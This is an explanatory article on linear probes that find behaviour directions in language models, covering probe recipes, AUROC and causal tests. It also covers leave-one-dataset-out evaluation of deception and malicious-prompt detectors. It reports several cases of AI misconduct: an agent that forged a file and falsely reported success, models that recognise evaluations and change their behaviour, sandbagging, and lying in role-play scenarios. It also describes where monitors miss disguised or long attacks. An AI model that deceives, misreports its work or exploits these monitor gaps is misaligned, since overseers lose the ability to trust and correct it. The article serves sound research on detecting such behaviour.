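# Testing a behaviour direction in a language model: held-out datasets, random-direction baselines and causal claims

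## How a linear probe finds a behaviour direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to find out whether they carry a given piece of information. In large language models, that information is often about behaviour, such as whether an answer is deceptive or flatters the user. Training produces one weight for each activation, and together the weights define a direction in the space of activations. For a deception probe, deceptive answers tend to fall further along this direction than honest ones. Researchers use such directions as detectors. Many also take them as evidence that the model represents deception, or that it relies on that representation when it deceives. Both claims go well beyond a classifier's good performance on one benchmark, and each needs its own tests.

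The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each layer of an image network. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, but it can make the information easier for a linear classifier to use, and a probe measures only that ease. On handwritten digits, probes on a network with random, untrained weights improved from 8% error to 2%, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

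Linear probes are attractive for language models because the models' words can mislead. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that had to forward an emailed return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own "return label" file under the original name, sent that, and reported success. It earned a higher task score than an agent that admitted the failure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) want lie detectors for auditing and monitoring models and for investigating their behaviour afterwards, but they conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Sycophancy, which means deferring to a user's stated belief over the accurate answer, is hard to identify from text because a sycophantic reply and a sincere agreement can be the same sentence.

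According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic found that its models recognised some evaluations and changed their behaviour, which makes those evaluations a weaker guide to behaviour elsewhere. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking a model whether it suspects a test is not much help, because the question reveals the test. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic measured test recognition above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, using a tool that translates internal numbers into text (not a linear probe). In most of them, the model's own words showed almost no recognition.

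### Activations and labelled examples

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer, at a given token position, is an *activation*, written h. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines activations this way and uses models in which h has several thousand entries. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model has 1,600 activations, so anyone training a probe must choose among them.

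A probe also needs examples with and without the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used pairs. In their deception pairs, both members contain the same unfinished answer, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The members differ only in the system prompt (the instruction that precedes the conversation), which describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. Bajwa and Poesio took activations only from the seven tokens of the answer, since the system prompt contains the label. Strictly, the pair contrasts two instructions, because the answer breaks off before any lie has occurred.

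Their sycophancy pairs differ in the reply instead. In one pair, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply agrees, and the candid reply gives the correct country, Kyrgyzstan. In 29% of the candid examples, the reply agrees with a professor who is right, to keep the probe from simply learning to detect agreement. Bajwa and Poesio did not check afterwards whether the probe distinguished the two kinds of agreement, which they list as a limitation.

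### Choosing the layer and the token

The usual way to choose a layer is to train a probe at every layer and keep the best. Bajwa and Poesio did this with five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting probes on four fifths of the training data and scoring them on the remaining fifth. Of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, they chose layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for recognising that a conversation has high stakes. The exact layer may matter less than this suggests. Sadeghi and Becker compared ten depths in three models and found that, from three eighths of the way up, detection scores varied by at most 0.04 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

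It matters which data is used to choose the layer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe at each of 80 layers on each of six training sets, making 480 probes. For each training set, they picked the layer that scored best on one evaluation set, then reported scores of 0.642 to 0.829 on that same evaluation set. Each score is the best of 80 attempts, so it probably overstates the probe's performance somewhat.

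In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) experimented to find where to take activations. They ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, copying in activations from the true run one layer and position at a time. If a copied activation shifted the model's answer towards "true", that activation affected the answer. One group of these activations was at the end of the statement, and Marks and Tegmark used those at the closing punctuation mark. Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by word, so all statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or false.

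When the behaviour spreads over many tokens, researchers *pool* the tokens' activations or scores, combining them into one by averaging, taking the maximum, or learning a weight for each token (attention pooling). No method is best in every case. Bajwa and Poesio found that the last token worked best for sycophancy, where the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, while methods that use every token worked best for high stakes. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions at the last token, and performance fell by up to 0.10 when they scored every token and kept the maximum.

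### Three recipes for a direction

Write μ₁ for the average activation with the behaviour and μ₀ for the average without it. The simplest recipe, *difference in means*, subtracts one from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

*Logistic regression* learns w from the labels. It turns each activation into a predicted probability of the behaviour,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h is the dot product (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and b is a constant. It then picks the w and b that minimise −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over the examples, with y = 1 for the behaviour and y = 0 otherwise. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights.

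The *Fisher discriminant* adjusts the mean difference by the within-class covariance Σ, a table of how much the entries of h vary, separately and together, among examples with the same label:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the entries vary independently, multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ divides each entry's gap by its variance, so a small but steady gap can outweigh a large, noisy one. The resulting vector w gives the scores the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance of any direction. With thousands of entries and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker use (Σ + λI)⁻¹ instead, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows very large, the direction of w approaches that of the difference in means. Whichever method produces w, dividing it by its length gives the behaviour direction as a unit vector.

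The Fisher discriminant and the difference in means point the same way when both classes spread equally in every direction, and generally differ when some directions are noisier than others. With enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. But a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions can usually be separated perfectly, and then logistic regression with a weak penalty tends towards the *maximum-margin* direction, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the feature's interference, whereas the difference in means still points along the truth direction, provided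 the feature varies independently of truth.

How much the directions from different methods differ depends heavily on the data. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues applied all three methods to activations from conflicts between system and user instructions, to predict which side the model would follow. Each method did well at its best layer, with balanced accuracy of 0.81 for the difference in means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for a lightly regularised Fisher discriminant. But the directions had little in common. The average absolute cosine (1 for the same line, 0 for a right angle) was 0.022 between difference in means and Fisher, and only 0.296 between Fisher and logistic regression, the closest pair. By contrast, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.98 and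 0.99 between logistic regression and the mean difference for compassion in two models. For honesty, the cosines were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower one in the model whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

Changing the training prompts also changes the direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built difference-in-means vectors from seven types of prompt and got distinct directions for the same behaviour, with similar overall effects. The phrase "the deception direction" is therefore imprecise, because the direction a researcher finds depends on the examples and method used.

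Researchers can also use such a direction to intervene on the model while it runs. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change what the model does. *Ablation* means removing a direction, or a set of directions, from the activations. The method that finds the best direction for detecting a behaviour may not find the one that changes it most.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

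The *score* of an activation is w·h, its position along the direction. The probe flags every activation that scores above a chosen *threshold*. Nguyen and colleagues used one dataset to choose the threshold that maximised the share of tests flagged plus the share of non-tests left unflagged, and kept that threshold for all the other datasets.

Most papers report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random example with the behaviour scores above a random example without it. Suppose three deceptive answers score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The deceptive answer with 2.1 scores above all three honest answers, and the other two deceptive answers each score above two. The deceptive answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78.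 A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the scores carry information but with the sign reversed.

Adding 10 to all six scores would leave the AUROC at 0.78, but a threshold of 0.6, which had caught two of the three deceptive answers, would now flag all six answers. Scores shift like this between recipes and between datasets, so Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy. However, AUROC can make a detector look better than it is at the low false-alarm rates a monitor would need. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a probe for false claims by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms and 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

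### A two-coordinate example

In a simple example, a model's activations have only two entries. The first represents the behaviour, deception, and is around 4 for deceptive answers and around 0 for honest ones. The second represents text format and is around 4 for bulleted lists and around 0 for plain prose. If every deceptive answer in the training dataset happens to be a list and every honest answer is prose, the format becomes a *surface cue*, a feature of wording, format or source that predicts the label without being the behaviour.

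Four deceptive examples might lie at (5, 4.5), (5, 3.5), (3, 4.5) and (3, 3.5), and four honest ones at (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). A probe that uses only the behaviour coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, but so does a probe that uses only the format coordinate, so the labels give no reason to prefer one over the other.

The recipes weight the behaviour and format coordinates differently. The gap between the class means is 4 on both coordinates, so the difference in means weights them equally. Within each class, the behaviour coordinate has a variance of 1 and the format coordinate has a variance of ¼. Fisher divides the gaps by these variances, getting 4 and 16, and so gives the format coordinate four times the weight. As its penalty approaches zero, logistic regression gives a direction parallel to (2, 3), the difference between the two nearest opposing examples,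 (3, 3.5) and (1, 0.5).

The table gives the AUROC of each direction on the training data and on two new datasets. One reverses the formats, so deceptive answers are prose and honest ones are lists. In the other, all answers are prose. The scatter within each class is the same in all three datasets.

| Direction | Weights (behaviour, format) | Training data | Formats reversed | All prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
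| Behaviour only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Format only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference in means | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, vanishing penalty | (2, 3) | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Fisher discriminant | (1, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0.875 |

Five directions that all separate the training data perfectly have AUROCs ranging from 0 to 1 when the formats are reversed. The all-prose dataset is a much easier test. The Fisher direction relies heavily on format but still gets an AUROC of 0.875 there, because every answer has the same format and so format can't affect the ranking. Thresholds transfer less well than rankings. On the all-prose data, the difference-in-means direction still has an AUROC of 1, but two of the four deceptive answers score below 4, the midpoint between the two training classes.

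This does not mean that the difference in means is safe in general, or that Fisher's method is unsafe. If the two variances were exchanged, so that the format was the noisier coordinate, Fisher's weights would be (4, 1) and it would score perfectly on the reversed test. The coordinate a probe relies on depends on the spread in the training data. The researcher usually does not know what the coordinates are.

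Similar cases occur in real models. Marks and Tegmark suggest that, in statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlates with a close association between the two names. Adding "not" reverses the correlation, because the names are still closely associated but the statement is now false. Training probes on both the statements and their negations improved their average accuracy on other datasets, with most of the gain on other negated statements.

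In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) deliberately created the ambiguity with a simple game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit always matches the answer the rules require, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For a model that had learned through reward to lie on every rival trial, the ally-trained truth probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials labelled with the true bit, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It does show that a linear probe could still recover the true bit from activations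 where the ally-trained probe scored near zero.

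## Three readings of an accurate probe

A high score on a single dataset is easy to get. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest of that dataset. Nine of the ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993.

Researchers interpret scores like these in three ways. The *mechanism reading* is that the model represents the behaviour along the probe's direction and uses that representation when it acts. The more modest *detector reading* is that the direction is useful if it flags the behaviour reliably, whatever its role inside the model. The *dataset reading* is that the score mostly reflects how someone put the examples together. The mechanism and detector readings can both be true of one probe, since a direction the model uses may also be a good detector.

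### The direction as part of the mechanism

Marks and Tegmark made the original case for the mechanism reading, using true and false statements. They used "truth" to mean only factual accuracy and chose simple, uncontroversial statements that the models very probably understood. Each dataset had one topic and one template, such as the meaning of a Spanish word or the comparison of two numbers. Further datasets contained negations of these statements, or pairs of them joined by "and" or "or". Statements within a dataset therefore differed in little except their truth, but topic and structure varied across datasets, so a probe that had only learned the quirks of one template should fail on the others.

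Marks and Tegmark used three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, and first looked for structure in the activations without using the true/false labels. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed separate groups along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The direction from the false group to the true group sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion model, it was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion model it was the same for both. They took this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract features.

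In the two larger models, their probes trained only on number comparisons also classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy under all three training methods. Shared wording can hardly explain this transfer.

Plausibility might explain a probe's accuracy, because true statements are often more predictable than false ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave its text was 0.95 among the translations and −0.89 among the negated translations. Marks and Tegmark therefore built a dataset of non-factual text in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this distinction did well on some true/false datasets, including the translations, but worse than chance on others, especially those where true statements are improbable. So the models encode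 something about truth that plausibility does not capture.

None of this shows that the models use the direction. To test that, Marks and Tegmark gave a model two statements already marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to mark. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would move the average false statement's score to that of the average true statement. Then they added the direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, subtracted it for each true one, and recorded D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the *normalised indirect effect* is

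NIE = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_false and D_true are the averages without any intervention. An NIE of 0 means that the intervention did nothing, and 1 means that the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it marked genuinely true ones. If D averaged −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raised the false ones to 0.56, the NIE would be 1.36/1.6, or 0.85.

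The table gives results for directions from two training sets. The test statements were always Spanish translations, which neither training set contained.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
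| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction derived from statements about cities could reverse a model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary, which strongly supports the mechanism reading. The two truth directions in the 13-billion-parameter model classified the translations about equally well but had very different effects, so accuracy was a poor guide to how much a direction affected the model's answers.

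The plausibility directions are harder to explain. The direction found by difference in means was a poor truth classifier overall, yet it moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts on false statements 70% of the way towards "true". In the 70-billion-parameter model, its effect on false statements was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a direction found from city statements without negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be due to the close link between truth and plausibility in the translations. If so, a large effect on the model's answers does not identify the feature that produced it. The experiment also concerned verdicts on statements in the prompt, and a model can judge a statement correctly and still lie about it.

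Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason why a model would learn a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so the truth of an earlier statement helps to predict what follows. The network first memorised individual facts and, after much longer training, began to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error. Experiments on pretrained language models fitted the same pattern. A model that learns a truth direction this way also uses it, because the direction is learned through its contribution to the model's predictions.

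The argument is harder to apply to deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception, in which a model acts because of what someone else will come to believe, from reflex-like responses to a cue. They expect the reflex-like kinds to come from mechanisms with little in common. If so, no single direction could be the mechanism of all deception.

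### The direction as a detector

A monitor can detect deception without finding its cause. Smith and colleagues point out that a feature could be active whenever a model lies but be only a by-product of the lie. Such a feature would still be useful to a lie detector if it appeared consistently.

The best-known attempt to build such a detector is by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta. Each simple fact in their training data appeared twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. Bajwa and Poesio copied this design for their Pluto pairs, in which the answer breaks off before it becomes true or false.

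The tests were very different from the short factual statements in the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. Another test involved sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. A third has 371 scenarios in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. That is much better evidence than a high score on more factual statements, because a conversation about a trade shares little surface wording with the training data.

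The Apollo probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and Parrack and colleagues (2025) later found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. Results on other models and datasets have been much more mixed. Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo's default instructions to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and it had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure.

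A probe can also rank answers well and still miss every lie. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog note that even a perfect lie detector would score only what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

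Probes are attractive despite these faults because they need little computation. Using a second language model to read every conversation can double the cost of a service, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by McKenzie and colleagues (2025) in which probes for high-stakes conversations performed comparably to specially trained language models with up to a million times less computation.

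Companies now use probes to catch misuse, which usually means detecting harmful requests or answers rather than deception by the model. Because harmful traffic is rare, false alarms are the main difficulty. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches every harmful exchange but flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's answer, a two-stage cascade. A linear probe screens all traffic for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which uses more computation and combines a probe with a separate language model. False alarms at the first stage are tolerable because that stage refuses nothing itself. In a trial run on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges,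 compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor. It used about a fortieth as much computation as a single language-model classifier that reads whole exchanges, and an eighth as much as a cascade without probes. In 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a technique that drew out detailed answers to all eight test questions.

This success came from the whole system, so it does not show that the probe would be reliable alone. The system could also succeed even if Claude, Anthropic's model, did not use the probe's direction for anything.

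*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changes in batch size or numerical precision have little effect on a probe's verdict on a fixed prompt. Changing the kind of prompt can have a larger effect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations but no very long prompts. The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself used as the classifier.

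| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest average in a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

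The simple linear probe missed about one short attack in seven and almost every long one. Averaging is a likely cause, since a harmful request of 1,000 tokens contributes only about 0.1% of the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Taking the highest running average instead solved that problem, but it raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. A direction can be sound while the detector built on it fails, because the detector also depends on the pooling method and the threshold.

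The attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, did much better overall. It passes activations through a small neural network first, so it does not correspond to a single direction. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain reduced errors further, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on these findings. However, the attention probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. For the detector reading, the Gemini work supports using probes as a low-compute part of a monitoring system, but gives little reason to trust one on inputs unlike those tested.

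### The score as a record of the dataset

The classic evidence for the dataset reading is that truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the truth probes of Azaria and Mitchell (2023) on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, and were trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. When scientific facts were held out of the training data and used as the test set, accuracy was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. That result alone could reasonably suggest that the probes recognised truth across topics.

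Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, although guessing would have scored about 50% because about half of the negated statements were true. This suggests that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

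They found a similar problem in a method that uses no truth labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues (2022) devised, gives a probe pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If p₊ is the probe's output for the statement and p₋ its output for the negation, training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term rewards outputs that add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence. A probe for truth would make both terms zero, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe came close to that second solution. At the last layer it gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had included a normalisation step to prevent this, but it didn't work on these statements.

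Marks and Tegmark reduced the negation failure with better data. Performance on negated statements also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that linear probes trained on plain city statements in Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10, but generalised well from the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last layers of their model, so this does not explain the earlier failure. Their different model and more flexible type of probe may explain it.

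Levinstein and Herrmann also make a broader argument that does not depend on negation. Training or testing a truth probe requires statements with reliable labels, which tend to be uncontroversial and easy to check. On such data, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "true and easily verified online", so a probe for any of these properties would get the same high score. Researchers cannot confidently label the statements that would distinguish these properties, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage causes unemployment. Marks and Tegmark accept that this limitation applies to "commonly believed" and "verifiable".

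Deception datasets have a similar problem. Smith and colleagues observe that the prompt in the insider-trading test tells the model to play a trading bot named Alpha, with an elaborate persona. The model may be deceiving its manager or writing the part of a bot that does so. The label "deceptive" fits both, so a high AUROC on this test doesn't show whether the probe detects deception or the playing of a dishonest character. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess who would write the prompts in MASK, a common honesty benchmark. For most parts of the benchmark, Gemini often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real users.

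Levinstein and Herrmann accept that language models could have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of the truth might well help a model predict text, which is close to the mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues later demonstrated. But they object to inferring beliefs from a probe's accuracy. They compare the probe to someone who makes excellent stock market forecasts by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own. Likewise, a probe can extract accurate information from activations that the model uses in some other way or not at all.

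### Four questions that separate the readings

All three readings are compatible with a high AUROC on one benchmark. They lead to different expectations on four further questions.

| Question | If the mechanism reading is right | If the detector reading is right | If the dataset reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the direction work on datasets it never saw? | Yes, wherever the model uses the same representation | Yes, at a fixed threshold, on the kinds of input the monitor will meet | Only where the surface cues carry over, with an AUROC below 0.5 where they reverse |
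| Does it beat a direction with no content? | Yes, both at detecting the behaviour and at changing it | Yes, at detecting it | Often not, if the two classes differ in many ways at once |
| Is the difference statistically sound? | Yes, and it recurs from one dataset to the next | Yes, with error rates known precisely enough to set a threshold | It may look sound across examples but not across datasets |
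| Does the model use the direction to produce the behaviour? | Yes | It may or may not | No, or only through a feature that accompanies the behaviour |

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that a probe trained on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of only 0.606 on a new dataset, sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869, although it could use only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. The information was therefore available, but the first probe had picked the wrong direction. This failure refutes the claim that the first probe's direction is a general deception detector, but leaves open whether a better one exists.

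Comparing a probe with random directions can expose a weak benchmark. The probe in *The Geometry of Lies* had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset, but random directions scored as high as 0.926 on the same data, so a direction could score nearly as well without being chosen to detect deception. Beating random directions is weaker evidence than losing to them, because a direction that tracks bulleted lists would also beat most random directions on a dataset where deceptive responses use bullets.

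How much evidence a set of examples provides depends on what a researcher wants to generalise to. A thousand examples from one template can show that a probe works on that template, but they provide only one test of whether it works on a new one. Someone building a monitor also needs a lot of data to measure rare errors. If a probe raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to about 0.3%, which is six times the rate at which Anthropic's cascade flagged traffic.

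The causal question matters most for the mechanism reading. If adding or removing the direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, that is evidence against the mechanism reading, unless the intervention was too weak or in the wrong place. It is not evidence against using the direction as a detector. A positive result also needs careful interpretation, since Marks and Tegmark's plausibility direction changed whether the models labelled statements true or false but did not reliably indicate which statements were true.

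## How leave-one-dataset-out testing works

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing checks whether a probe works on datasets it wasn't trained on. The researcher holds out each dataset in turn and trains the probe on the rest, so ten datasets give ten tests.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has K datasets, D₁ to D_K, all labelled for the same behaviour.

1. Set one dataset, Dᵢ, aside.
2. Train a probe on the other K − 1 datasets together, and use only those datasets to choose the layer, the penalty on large weights and the threshold.
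3. Score every example in Dᵢ with that probe and calculate the AUROC or accuracy.
4. Put Dᵢ back, set the next dataset aside and start again with a new probe.

The result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the probe trained without Dᵢ and M is the chosen measure. Each round is a fold.

The K results come from K different probes, each with its own direction. Together they test the training method, and good results mean that the method tends to find directions that work on new data. If the researcher then trains a final probe on all K datasets, LODO has not tested that probe.

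Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the examples together and divides them into parts called folds, usually five or ten. Each fold then contains examples from nearly every dataset, so the probe trains on examples from the same sources it is tested on. *Cross-validation*, a page in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, describes the same problem with medical data. A flexible model can learn the peculiarities of individual patients, so all of a patient's samples should go in the same fold. LODO likewise keeps all of a dataset's examples in the same fold.

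The procedure comes from *domain generalisation*, a branch of machine learning that studies training on some kinds of data and predicting on others. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used collections of images from several "domains", such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. They compared plain training on the combined data with eight algorithms meant to generalise better, and none of the eight beat plain training by more than one point on average.

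*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which the domains were real hospitals, cameras, countries or users. A tumour classifier was 93.2% accurate on new slides from the hospitals in its training data, but 70.3% on slides from another hospital.

### How much ordinary cross-validation overstates

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the procedure to probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some malicious prompts are plain requests for harmful help. Others are *jailbreaks*, worded to get around a model's safety training, or *prompt injections*, which hide instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company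 Enron. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 folds.

The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. This means the probe ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts the wrong way round in cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 under LODO. Fomin found AUROC gaps of 0.080 to 0.165 between the two tests across four models from three families.

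Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison for each source. The middle column gives the probe's accuracy when its training data included other examples from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Same source in training | Dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
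| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so the probe's false-alarm rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

Deepset has low LODO accuracy but a small gap. A low score on a held-out dataset can mean that the probe failed to transfer or that the dataset is hard. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting heads of wheat, which is harder where the plants grow close together, so a detector trained in Europe might do worse in North America even if it transferred well. They keep the test data fixed and compare two models, only one of which was trained on data from the test domain. By that standard, Deepset is hard for this kind of probe even when other Deepset examples are in the training data, while Jayavibhav is easy once the probe has seen other examples from it. The comparison in the table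 is approximate because the two columns use different samples. The overall comparison doesn't have that problem, since cross-validation and LODO both score every prompt once.

The size of the gap varies unpredictably. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks that hide instructions in the output of software tools. When it was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller model from Alibaba, caught none.

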